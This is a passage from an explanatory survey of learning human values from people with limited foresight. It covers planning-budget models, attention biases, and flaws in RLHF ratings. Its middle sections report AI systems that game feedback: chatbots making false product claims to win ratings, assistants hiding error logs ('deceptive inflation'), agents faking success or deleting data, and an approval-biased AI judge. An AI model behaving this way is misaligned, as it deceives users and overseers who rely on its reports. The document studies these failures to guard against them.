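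Eight people watched ten such walks, six of which were inefficient or failed, and judged during each walk which gem the person wanted. The search-budget model's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with their judgments, compared with 0.51 for a Boltzmann model. In one walk, the person turned back to fetch a key that they needed only for the blue gem. The human judges and the search-budget model switched to the blue gem as the likely goal, but the Boltzmann model still favoured the yellow one, because under that model the person could plausibly have undone earlier moves by mistake.

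The researchers also tested the methods on simulated people in four tasks. The table shows how often the methods ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the person's moves.

| Task | Possible goals | Search budget | Boltzmann | Boltzmann with advance knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
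| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The ordinary Boltzmann learner did no better than guessing in two of the tasks. It has to calculate the value of every action for every goal, and those calculations hadn't finished in the large tasks, so the poor results don't show that its assumptions about human error were wrong. The last column shows a Boltzmann learner that was given the observed routes in advance and could focus its calculations on them. It ranked the true goal first more often than the search-budget model did, but an observer watching events as they happen can't know the routes in advance. The main advantage of the search-budget model in these tests was therefore speed. In the doors task, it took an average of 0.86 seconds per move, compared with 154 seconds for the ordinary Boltzmann learner.

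The method also worked fairly well on real people, even though the researchers didn't know how they planned. Five people each supplied 30 routes, and the true goal ranked first 79% of the time in the doors task and 73% in the block task. But the learner only had to pick the goal from a short list, not infer how much the person wanted one gem compared with another. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), which teaches robots from a few demonstrations, removes the need for a list by inferring goals written as short computer programs. These programs can describe subgoals and the order in which someone likes to do things.

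Every action in the four tasks had a guaranteed result, but replanning also suits people who neglect the branches of a conditional plan. Suppose the baker thinks only about getting a pitch at the fair, and would consider the café only after a refusal. She then values the fair at 56 and sells to her neighbour for 58. A learner that models her planning this way raises its probability for the lower value of a good day from 0.50 to 0.59 after one sale and to 0.75 after three. The learner that assumed complete planning raised it to 0.63 and 0.82. The correction is modest because even a baker who ignores the café is more likely to sell to her neighbour if she cares less about the fair.

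### Budgets that vary from choice to choice

People don't always look equally far ahead. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, assume that a person draws a new budget b for each choice. The learner infers how likely each budget is, along with the reward:

P(a | s) = Σ P(b) · P(a | s, R, b)

The sum runs over all budgets. Planning separately for each one could be slow, but the learner can often avoid this because many search methods are "anytime" algorithms, which improve an answer step by step and can stop at any point. A search to depth three passes through depths one and two. In the two-option example, one such search gives option B a value of 0 at depth one, 0 at depth two and 10 at depth three, so the learner can see the predicted choice at each depth.

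Occasional deep thought makes the person easier to learn from. Suppose they look two steps ahead in 80% of choices and see the whole plan in the other 20%. If R is 10, they choose A 58% of the time:

0.8 × 0.731 + 0.2 × 0.000123 = 0.585

If R is 0, they choose it 73% of the time at either depth. A learner that knows how often the person looks further can tell these rates apart. After 100 choices, the odds will typically be about 140 to 1 in favour of R = 10. When the depth never varied, no number of choices between A and B could have shown this.

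Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on simulated agents in a maze with five exits of different value. The agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. In places the learner hadn't seen before, it correctly predicted 44% of their moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model and 16% for a model that fixed the depth at 20 for every agent. The test was easy in some respects, because the learner already included how the agents searched and how they valued unexplored parts of the maze.

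The method recovered the agents' budgets almost perfectly, and Jacob and colleagues concluded that the remaining prediction errors came from mistakes about the rewards. This is discouraging for value learning, because the method learned how far ahead the agents looked more accurately than what they wanted. The Boltzmann model missed the difference in depth, estimating about the same reliability for agents that looked one step ahead and agents that looked 20.

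The researchers also applied the method to human chess games. They assumed that players wanted to win and inferred only how much they searched before each move. The inferred amount of search rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available, as one would expect. But predictions improved only slightly. The method predicted 44.2% of moves when it grouped players by rating. A rival method that adjusted how much players relied on their first impressions of a move predicted 43.8%, and a model with no search predicted 42.1%. In a game where one person describes a colour and another has to pick it out, varying the depth of the speaker's reasoning didn't clearly improve predictions over a Boltzmann model.

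An assistant could use an inferred planning budget to decide when to help. Jacob and colleagues describe someone who walks to a more valuable exit when the route is easy to find but settles for a less valuable one when the route is hard to find. An assistant that infers this budget can offer a hint at the first turning. A Boltzmann learner has no basis for offering one, because the easy and hard routes are equally long and its predictions don't depend on how hard a route is to find.

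### Inferring what a person leaves out

A person may also look far enough ahead but leave something important out of the picture. Ho and colleagues' theory of simplified planning predicts which things people should leave out. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, reverse it to infer from people's behaviour what they tend to overlook. They add a bias to the theory's formula, so that the probability of planning with a set C of objects is

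P(C) ∝ exp( value of the plan made with C − number of objects in C + bias )

The bias is a sum of weights, one for each object in C. For example, a negative weight for ice makes a driver less likely to consider ice.

The main example is a simple driving game. Reaching the goal earns 100 points, hitting a traffic cone loses 10, and hitting a parked car loses 100 and ends the drive. On ice, the car slips sideways with probability 0.4. A driver without a bias avoids both ice patches on the road. A driver with a weight of −10 for ice crosses the first patch but avoids the second, and a driver with a weight of −100 crosses both and risks hitting parked cars.

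The formula explains this pattern. Suppose the driver loses 5 points on average by overlooking the first patch and 40 by overlooking the second, and noticing an object uses up 1 point. With a weight of −10, the net score for noticing the first patch is 5 − 1 − 10 = −6, so the driver notices it only 0.2% of the time. The score for the second patch is 40 − 1 − 10 = 29, so the driver almost always notices it. With a weight of −100, both scores are far below zero, and the driver almost never notices either patch.

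The same arithmetic shows why some biases are hard to recover. If overlooking a parked car loses a driver 90 points, a driver with a weight of −50 for parked cars still has a score of 39 for noticing it, and a driver with a weight of +50 has a score of 139. Both always notice the car, so a learner can't tell them apart by their driving. In a test with 1,000 simulated drivers, Banerjee and colleagues recovered the weights for cones and ice well but those for parked cars poorly. A bias that never changes behaviour does no harm in the situations observed, but the same driver might overlook a parked car elsewhere, where hitting it seems less serious, and the learner would have no warning.

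Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which has no model of attention, fitted poorly when Banerjee and colleagues applied it to a simulated driver who tended to overlook ice. They gave the method the true rewards and let it treat the driver as someone who likes ice, by adding bonuses for driving on it. The method could also adjust the noise and the discount rate. The original driver crossed two ice patches between cones about equally often, while the best-fitting driver mostly crossed the first one and sometimes failed to reach the goal. A more flexible set of bonuses might have fitted better, but it would have moved the learner further from what the driver wanted.

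The researchers then moved to a realistic simulator with ten traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, a collection of recorded road traffic. They generated 215 simulated drivers who differed in how other vehicles' motion affected which ones they watched. The researchers could reliably recover these tendencies from about 12 minutes of driving per simulated driver. To keep the calculation manageable, they assumed that each driver attended to only one other vehicle. For a scene with 15 vehicles, this meant checking 15 possibilities instead of all 32,768 combinations.

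In all these tests, the learner knew the reward and had to infer only the bias. A value learner would have to infer the reward as well. In the two-option example, the method could work out that a person overlooks rewards on the third step if it already knew what those rewards were worth to them. Banerjee and colleagues leave the joint inference of rewards and attention to future work, along with tests on real people and on drivers whose attention changes during the trip.

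### Depth that changes with the situation

A pedestrian may look far ahead on an empty road but only a step or two ahead when a car is close. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) infer a reward and let the planning depth vary with the state. They used data from 52 people crossing a road on foot in one game and 47 people overtaking cars on a highway in another.

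Their starting point was adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer trains a simulated player to earn a reward and keeps adjusting the reward until it can no longer tell the simulated player's actions from the real ones. The standard version has a single simulated player who plans over the full horizon. Kim and colleagues instead trained four players on one shared reward. In the crossing game, these players added up rewards over 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps. In the highway game, they did so over 12 to 24 steps, which is 2.4 to 4.8 seconds of driving. A further network, called a router, then learned how much weight to give each player in each state:

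P(a | s) = Σ P(h | s) · P(a | s, h)

Here h is the planning depth. The table shows how often each method's most probable action matched the person's, in road layouts and traffic scenarios held out of training.

| Method | Crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Full horizon (standard) | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| One limited depth | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Several depths, fixed within each attempt | 0.617 | 0.675 |
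| Several depths, varying with the state | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Copying people's actions without a reward | 0.689 | 0.794 |
| Rule based on the time to a collision | 0.485 | 0.794 |

Accuracy rose from 0.549 to 0.647 in the crossing game and from 0.629 to 0.718 in the highway game. Much of the improvement in the crossing game came from simply limiting the planning depth, while letting the depth vary with the state made the largest difference in the highway game. The versions with limited depth also left out an adjustment to the reward that the standard version includes, so depth may not explain all of the improvement.

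These results show that the method predicts actions better, but they don't show that it found the right reward. Nobody knows the players' true rewards, and the scoring rules don't reveal them, because a player may care more or less about a collision than its effect on the score suggests. Accurate prediction is also weak evidence of the right reward, as the last two rows of the table show. A program that copied people's actions and contained no reward predicted them better than the method did in both games. A simple rule about the time to a collision also beat the method in the highway game.

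The new method learned rewards similar to the standard method's. Their correlation was about 0.75 in the crossing game and 0.86 in the highway game, nearly as high as between two runs of the same method. The better predictions must therefore have come mostly from the planner. The correlation doesn't show whether the standard reward was already roughly right or both methods share an error.

The inferred reward at least differs from a record of what people did. It favoured walking forward over standing still in all ten kinds of situation compared, whereas people stood still more often in six of them. That makes sense if players wanted to get across and waited only because of the cars. A stronger test would put the same players under time pressure, which should lower their inferred planning depth but leave the inferred reward unchanged. Kim and colleagues suggest such an experiment to check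 the depth.

The researchers checked their estimates of planning depth against questionnaires. People whose depth varied more from state to state reported less anxiety (a correlation of −0.30), but this weakened to −0.23 and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers allowed for how well people played. In the highway game, impulsive people changed their depth more when a car was near. But the size of that change was only weakly reproducible when the researchers retrained the model, so it is a poor basis for conclusions about any one driver.

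The depth limit is also weaker here than in the two-option example. Each simulated player adds up rewards over h steps and then uses a learned estimate for everything later, as in plan-until-habit. A player with a depth of two may therefore misjudge a reward on the third step, but doesn't ignore it. This is probably more realistic for crossing a road, which people have done thousands of times, but they may have no such estimate for an unfamiliar plan.

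### What each method needs and what it can find

*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) offers a useful way to compare such methods. Researchers choose a family of possible planners, fix some of its features, and estimate the rest from data. The learner then picks the planner closest to the real person, even if none is a good match. For example, suppose someone stops considering a branch of a plan once it includes a large loss, but the planners in the family differ only in how many steps they look ahead. The learner will pick a number of steps that roughly fits and may mistake the remaining errors for preferences.

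| Method | What the researchers supply | What the learner infers | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation and false beliefs | The form of discounting and a limited set of possible people | Utilities, beliefs, discount rate and type | A full plan for every possible person |
| Search budget with replanning | A list of goals and the search procedure | The goal and the current partial plan | About 1 to 28 seconds per move |
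| Varying budgets | The search procedure | How often each budget occurs and, in the maze, the rewards | About as much as the deepest search alone |
| Attention-aware planning | The rewards and a list of possible biases | The strength of each bias | A plan for every set of objects considered |
| State-dependent foresight | A few possible depths and one reward for all of them | The reward and the depth in each state | 4.0 to 4.4 times the standard method |

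Only some of these methods infer a reward, and none of the tests compared an inferred reward with what real people were known to value. The test that came closest had five people pursue goals from a known list. The chess results come from real players, but their goal was assumed rather than inferred. The maze and driving results come from simulated agents that planned just as the learner assumed.

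These methods also assume that a person's way of planning stays the same over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* notes this assumption in Evans and colleagues' work and several later papers. If someone gets better at looking ahead with practice, a learner that pools their early and late choices will infer a planning depth between the earlier and later ones.

*Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) reviews a series of contests to predict how people choose between gambles. The results bear on how much structure researchers should impose on their models. With 90 pairs of gambles to learn from, models built on psychological theory tended to beat standard machine learning. With 210 pairs, fairly generic machine learning did better, and with about 10,000, a neural network with no built-in theory beat every existing psychological model.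 However, a mixture of classic theories did as well as the neural network and needed far less data.

Data on long conditional plans are much scarcer than data on gambles, and each plan can go in many directions. This favours models with a lot of built-in structure, such as a search budget or a few possible planning depths. It is also a reason to choose carefully which decisions to observe. In the two-option example, the learner found out more from three choices with R on the second step than it could from any number with R on the third. A learner that can ask questions should therefore get people to consider the later outcomes of a plan before they choose. For instance, it could ask a patient how they would feel about living with each result of an operation before asking which treatment they prefer.

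## What goes wrong when people rate an AI's plans or advice?

A developer can ask people to rate plans that an AI has written, as in RLHF, instead of watching them make plans. Raters still have to predict what each plan will lead to, though they don't have to search for a good one. Suppose an AI writes one plan that follows option A (1 now) and another that follows option B (10 on the third step). A rater who looks only two steps ahead sees 1 in the first plan and 0 in the second, and prefers the first 73% of the time. The usual formula for comparisons treats this preference exactly like a choice of A, so one such rating moves a learner's odds that the third-step reward is worth nothing to 5,900 to 1.

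The AI also writes what the rater reads, so it can change what the rater expects, a problem that doesn't arise when it learns by watching people. A plan that leaves out its risks looks better than the same plan with the risks listed. Training for high ratings will favour whatever makes raters expect good outcomes, even if those outcomes never come.

### Foresight and hindsight feedback

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, distinguish two values that a rating might measure. Someone has just received advice from an AI and is about to act on it. Let s be the state of the world, including facts the person doesn't know, and let z be the person's state of mind after the conversation. EU(s, z) is the expected utility of what follows if the world is in state s and the person acts as z leads them to. Then

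foresight value = Σ b(s | z) · EU(s, z)

hindsight value = Σ P(s) · EU(s, z)

Both sums run over all states s. In the first, b(s | z) is the probability the person assigns to s after the conversation. In the second, P(s) comes from a world model, an AI system that predicts outcomes without access to the conversation. Foresight feedback is a rating people give before they know the consequences, and hindsight feedback is a rating they give after seeing the consequences or a simulation of them.

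For example, a shopper needs an 8K television, and there is a 0.2 chance that the one on sale is 8K. Buying it is worth 1 if it is 8K and −1 if it isn't.

| What the chatbot tells the shopper | Shopper's belief that it has 8K | Decision | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It probably lacks 8K | 0.20 | Doesn't buy | 0 | 0 |
| It has 8K | 0.95 | Buys | 0.90 | −0.60 |

Training on foresight feedback rewards the false claim, while training on hindsight feedback penalises it. The world model doesn't have to be exact, since the false claim would still score −0.40 if the model's estimated chance of 8K were 0.3. But if that estimate were above 0.5, hindsight feedback would reward the false claim too. The advantage of hindsight feedback is that nothing the chatbot tells the shopper can change the world model's estimate.

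A simulation also has to stop somewhere. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after N steps changes the difference in value between two courses of events by at most

γ^(N+1) · (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, this limit is 3.1 for ten steps and 0.05 for fifty. With γ = 0.99, it is still about 60 for fifty steps, so people who care about the distant future need much longer simulations. In the two-option example, a simulation that stopped after two steps would show a short-sighted rater nothing new.

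### Training chatbots on simulated outcomes

Liang and colleagues turned this idea into a training method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). They tested it on chatbots that advised people on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each customer had three options and one requirement, such as 8K resolution. The chatbot could see a table of the options' features, with some entries blank, and the customer had to ask about the features. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers. It talked to the chatbots of two competing stores, decided what to buy, and chose the store with the better service. With immediate feedback, it chose the store right after the conversations. With hindsight feedback, it first learned how the purchase had turned out.

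Because the researchers set the requirements, they could calculate each customer's true utility. It was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that didn't meet the requirement. For a suitable purchase, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. The table shows the results for the shopping chatbot, which was built on the small model Llama-2-7B. Ratings were also on a scale from −1 to 1.

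| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the large model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

When the chatbot was trained on immediate feedback, customer satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell. True utility ended at −0.71, which means that at least 71% of these customers bought something that didn't meet their requirement, and that on average they would have been better off buying nothing. The chatbot had learned to make false claims. In one test, a customer wanted an 8K television, and none of the televisions had 8K. The chatbot said that two of them did, while the chatbot trained with hindsight correctly said that none did.

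The restaurant and course chatbots showed the same pattern. The effects also spread beyond the training task. The researchers trained another chatbot only on shopping, then gave it standard tests of truthfulness. On a set of tests for made-up facts, its average score was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training with immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two chatbots, using answers that the chatbots had generated in advance. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy. Those who bought something then found out whether it met their requirement, and could keep it or return it. Everyone then rated the service again.

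| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were nearly equal, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. The ratings differed once people knew what they had bought.

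### How far do these results reach?

The human participants only tested the finished chatbots. The feedback used in training came from a language model, whose judgments may differ from people's. Liang and colleagues checked this by having 30 people judge each of ten shopping scenarios. The model agreed with the majority about the better store in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. But with only ten scenarios, a model whose true rate of agreement was 74% would still match the majority in all ten about one time in twenty. Majority votes also hide the mistakes of individual raters. The model's ratings could be less realistic for longer plans, since Liu and colleagues found that language models predicted people would choose more rationally than they do.

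The chatbots were also small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and larger models might respond differently to the same training. The outcomes were simple too, because a single fact about the product mostly determined whether a purchase was good. Someone following a long conditional plan may have to wait for several chance events and make several more decisions before the result is clear. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for such cases.

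In one of their failures, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one for $950 and one for $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight feedback mentioned only the more expensive one. The customer bought it because it was the only one they knew to be suitable. Hindsight feedback does little to discourage such an omission, because it covers only the product bought and not the alternatives. People rating a conditional plan have the same difficulty if they see only the branch that was followed. If the baker gets her pitch, the result doesn't show whether her plan for a refusal was any good.

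### Do raters judge the outcome or the decision?

A good decision can turn out badly, so the meaning of a rating depends on whether the rater is judging the decision or its outcome. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compares two models of how people choose between short stretches of behaviour, such as two clips of a moving vehicle. In the usual model, people tend to prefer the clip with more total reward.

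In their alternative, people tend to prefer the clip with less regret. Regret is the expected utility that the actions in a clip gave up, compared with the best actions available:

regret = Σ [ V*(s) − Q*(s, a) ]

The sum runs over the steps of the clip. As before, V*(s) is the value of state s under the best plan, and Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in s and acting optimally afterward. Both models use the usual formula for comparisons with β = 1. The first replaces each output's reward with the clip's total reward, and the second replaces it with the negative of the clip's regret.

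Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference between the summed-reward and regret models with a car near a brick wall. Suppose a crash has a reward of −100 and a scrape has a reward of −1. In one clip, the car drives from safety towards the wall, and the clip ends just before an unavoidable crash. The clip contains no negative reward, but its regret is 100. In the other clip, the car is already in danger and escapes with a scrape, the best outcome still possible. Its total reward is −1 and its regret is 0. The summed-reward model predicts that people will prefer the first clip, while the regret model predicts they will prefer the second.

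The two models make opposite assumptions about how far ahead raters plan. Under the summed-reward model, raters add up the rewards in the clip and ignore everything after it, whereas under the regret model they know the value of every state and action, which they could calculate only by planning perfectly to the end. Knox and colleagues note that raters with less expertise will be worse at recognising the best behaviour.

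A rater who looks a few steps ahead fits neither assumption. Suppose they see clips of only the first step of options A and B, and the reward on the third step is 10. With a planning depth of two, they prefer the clip of A, which earns 1 immediately. A learner that uses the regret model will again infer, with odds of 5,900 to 1, that the later reward is worthless. Under the summed-reward model, the learner can't infer anything about that reward because neither clip includes it.

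That caution leads to a mistake when the rater does foresee the 10 and prefers B, because the summed-reward learner then infers that B's first step is enjoyable in itself. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this kind of mistake, in which a learner treats a measure of how good each decision was as if it were the reward. A system could still act well on the mistaken reward in familiar situations, since the best decisions would score highest. But if the 10 were no longer available, the system would keep taking B's first step with nothing to gain. The two models make the same predictions if both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the task, and the result of every action is certain.

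Knox and colleagues taught participants a delivery game to find out which model fits people better. A van earned 50 for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost small amounts along the way. They designed the game so that bad driving was easy to spot but the best route was hard to find. Fifty people supplied 1,812 preferences between clips. The average log loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the summed-reward model, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model typically assigned a probability of about 57% to the preference a person gave, and the summed-reward model about 54%. So people seemed to consider where a clip was heading, but neither model came close to predicting their preferences exactly.

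The choice of model also determines what unlimited ratings could reveal. Suppose a risky action either wins w or loses 10, with equal probability, and the safe alternative is worth 0. The risk is worth taking if w is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, someone who reliably prefers the higher total will rank a win first, the safe result second and a loss last, so their ratings can't show which action is better. Someone who judges by regret would prefer a clip of the risky action when w is 11, even if the clip showed a loss. Knox and colleagues prove that such preferences always identify the best plans. But the proof assumes that raters judge by regret, which requires a flawless planning ability that people lack.

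Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge in either way, depending on their training and how the question is asked. In hindsight feedback, a rater who has just watched a plan fail may blame the plan for bad luck. If raters do this, showing them one simulated outcome per plan would produce the uninformative ranking described above.

Chatbot developers usually treat a whole answer as one step. In the summed-reward model, the discount factor has no effect on preferences between single steps, so developers cannot infer from the ratings how much the raters care about later consequences.

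### Raters who see only part of what happened

People can misjudge what an AI has already done as well as what will follow from it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a rater who sees only some of the events, forms a belief about the rest, and compares the expected utility of two courses of events under that belief. Ordinary RLHF doesn't account for the difference between what the rater believes happened and what did happen, so it trains the system to do whatever looks best to the rater.

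One of the paper's examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 3, a failure with a visible error −1, a failure with a hidden error −2, and no attempt 0. If half of all attempts succeed, an attempt is worth 1 on average when errors are shown and 0.5 when they are hidden.

The rater sees only the log, which is empty both when the assistant hides a failure and when it never tried. If the rater thinks there is a 0.2 chance that an empty log conceals a failure, they value it at 0.2 × (−2) = −0.4. Hiding errors then appears to be worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 1.3, compared with 1 for installing openly. RLHF will teach the assistant to hide errors unless the rater thinks the chance that an empty log conceals a failure is at least 0.5.

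Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The system looks better than the best honest behaviour because raters overestimate it by more. *Overjustification* is the reverse problem: the system gives up real value to stop raters from underestimating it. For instance, an assistant may print a long log that nobody wants to read, because the rater wouldn't otherwise believe the installation had worked. The paper proves that at least one of these problems must occur if events fully determine what the rater sees and RLHF selects a worse plan over the best one.

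Inflation and overjustification could both affect ratings of long plans. A planner inflates a plan by hiding a weak branch, and may overjustify a sound branch by defending it for pages.

If the learner knows exactly what raters believe, it can partly correct for this. In four simulated cases, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour. A version that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those to luck. Even with this correction, some ratings don't contain the information the learner needs. In the installation example, a success produces the same log whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error. Ratings of that log can't show whether people value the two kinds of success equally, so a reward function that favours hiding errors may fit all the feedback.

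### Modelling what raters believe

The learner in those simulations knew the probability that the rater assigned to every possible course of events. Nobody could write down such beliefs for a realistic task, and people probably don't have them. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose a simpler description, in which people think in terms of a limited number of features:

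rating = Σ (how strongly the rater believes a feature is present) × (how much they value it)

In an early RLHF experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Some raters watching on video approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp. Ordinary RLHF rewards the hand for being in front of the ball. A learner with an accurate model of the raters' beliefs would attribute their approval to grasping and train the robot to grasp the ball.

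A similar correction can work for code with a security flaw. Suppose a rater misses the flaw in a valid program and gives it a score of 1. If the rater misses every such flaw, the learner can't tell from the scores how much the rater minds them. But if the rater notices such a flaw in another valid program and scores it −4, the learner can infer that validity is worth 1 and a flaw −5. It can then correct the first score from 1 to −4.

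The learner needs data showing which program the rater saw the flaw in, and enough variety in what the rater noticed to work out the value of each feature. In the same way, a learner could correct ratings of plans whose third step the rater overlooked if it also had data on how the rater responded to similar outcomes that came early enough in a plan for the rater to notice.

Lang and Forré don't expect anyone to know a rater's features exactly. They prove that a different set of features works if it can reproduce every combination of true values and ratings that the real features allow, and if the ratings then leave no ambiguity about the true values. They suggest looking for such features inside large AI models, which may already represent many of the concepts people use. The paper contains no experiments. For long plans, the hardest part of the proposal is predicting what a particular rater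 believes will happen, which again requires a model of how people plan and where they go wrong.

### Rating long tasks done by AI agents

Many AI systems now carry out long tasks themselves, so raters have to judge records of what the systems did as well as their plans. According to *Transect* (2026), a single run can produce millions or sometimes billions of tokens. Raters may have to read hundreds or thousands of pages and connect events far apart in the record. A final score is much quicker to read, but it leaves out abandoned strategies, recoveries and attempts to cheat.

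The outcome a rater sees can also leave out serious harm. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science, and classified 6,967 mistakes. Even in runs that counted as solved, agents had deleted data, corrupted systems or faked their success. Hindsight feedback is poor in such cases because the rater sees the outcome but not all of the consequences.

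Developers often use AI judges to read such records. Rahman and colleagues tested six, and even the best identified the first mistake in fewer than a third of the runs. *AgentHorizon* (2026) reports a sign of bias towards approval in one judge, Qwen 3.6 27B, which assessed computer tasks without seeing the instructions. It passed 98.9% of the runs that matched their instructions and 98.9% of those that didn't. It could hardly have told the two groups apart without the instructions, but it could have rejected more runs overall. These results don't show how accurate people would be, but they suggest that replacing human raters with AI judges won't by itself make ratings of long tasks reliable.

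### What happens when people rate again later?

Outside the laboratory, people can change their minds about advice once they have used it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed eight people for two weeks with a browser extension that prompted them to rate their chatbot conversations, and to rate them again when an email arrived on a related subject. Of 182 conversations, 71 received a second rating, on average 44 hours after the first. Trust fell in 32 of these 71 and rose in 8, while accuracy ratings fell in 20 and rose in 3.

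In interviews, participants described what had changed their minds. One, relying on a chatbot, had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned it had been repealed. Another had followed a recipe and needed a video to understand it.

The study is too small to show how common such changes are. Of the five qualities compared, only trust showed a statistically significant change (p = 0.045), and its fall would not have been significant after a standard correction for five tests. More than two thirds of the conversations were about homework. An email on a related subject doesn't prove that someone acted on the advice, and the researchers had no objective measure of the outcomes. They also point out that hindsight bias, the tendency to see past outcomes as predictable, may have affected the second ratings.

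Evidence from many more users points the same way. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgments, or lead the user to act against their own values, for example by having the chatbot write every message in a romantic relationship. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received more approval than average.

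Approval was well below average, however, where users appeared to have already acted on the chatbot's value judgments or sent its messages. Some regretted it, and one wrote "it wasn't me". This is what one would expect from Liang and colleagues' experiment. But different people gave the ratings before and after acting, and users whose messages had gone badly may have been more likely to come back and mention it. Sharma and colleagues also found that a model trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness sometimes gave higher scores to the more harmful ones, so a preference for such answers can carry over into training.

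Later ratings are sometimes higher. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people found a chatbot slightly more useful with each session and became slightly more willing to take its advice. They may have seen the advice work or just got used to the chatbot. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a month-long study, found that an AI that sought a relationship with its users improved their mood during conversations more than an AI that avoided one. The benefit shrank over the sessions, and users' wellbeing was no better in the long run. A rating of any single conversation would not have shown this, even though nothing in the conversation was hidden or false.

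A second rating therefore helps only if the person has learned something relevant since the first. After two days, someone may know whether a recipe worked, but the results of a career plan or a course of treatment can take years to appear.

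## How can people be helped to judge long plans?

Someone choosing a career or a course of treatment has to judge the plan years before anyone can see how it turns out. At that stage, a computer can combine the person's own estimates, a tutor can teach them to plan better, or AI systems can criticise the plan. People who train an AI system can also judge its steps one at a time, as it takes them.

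### Letting a computer combine the pieces

In decision analysis, people supply the parts of a judgement and a computer does the arithmetic. Kleinmuntz's *Psychometric Investigations of Decomposition Methods in Subjective Probability Assessment* describes it as breaking a large problem down into alternatives, beliefs and preferences. The person lists the options, estimates how likely each event is given what has happened before it, and puts a value on each final outcome. The computer then works backward through the decision tree.

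Suppose a patient can have an operation now, or try tablets for six weeks and have the operation if they fail. The tablets work 40% of the time and the operation 80%. She prefers to operate now, because the operation is twice as likely to work. An analyst then asks her to value each outcome from 0 to 100:

| Plan | Course of events | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
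| Operate now | Operation works | 0.80 | 90 | 72 |
| Operate now | Operation fails | 0.20 | 30 | 6 |
| Tablets first | Tablets work | 0.40 | 100 | 40 |
| Tablets first | Tablets fail, operation works | 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48 | 85 | 40.8 |
| Tablets first | Tablets fail, operation fails | 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12 | 25 | 3 |

Operating now is worth 78 and trying the tablets first is worth 83.8, so by her own numbers her first judgement was wrong. She had compared 0.8 with 0.4 and overlooked that she could still have the operation later. If failed tablets had left her at 25 for good, trying them first would have been worth only 55, and she would have been right to reject it.

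Her numbers may be wrong too, but in this example they would have to be very wrong to change the answer. Trying the tablets first is still the better plan as long as they work more than 19% of the time. It is also still better if the six-week delay lowers the value of the later outcomes by up to about 15 points, instead of the 5 she estimated. Analysts look for such thresholds to find out which estimates deserve more thought.

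In other plans, errors in the pieces matter more. Suppose each probability she gives is typically off by 0.05 in a random direction. If the computer averages two equally likely cases, the errors partly cancel and the result is typically off by about 0.035. If it multiplies five steps that each have a probability of 0.9, the result is typically off by about 0.07. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* gives a general formula for how random errors carry over. Errors that all go in the same direction are worse. If she gives each of the five steps 0.95 instead of 0.9, the computer will get 0.77 for the whole plan instead of 0.59. Decision analysis therefore corrects mistakes in combining probabilities, but not optimism about every step.

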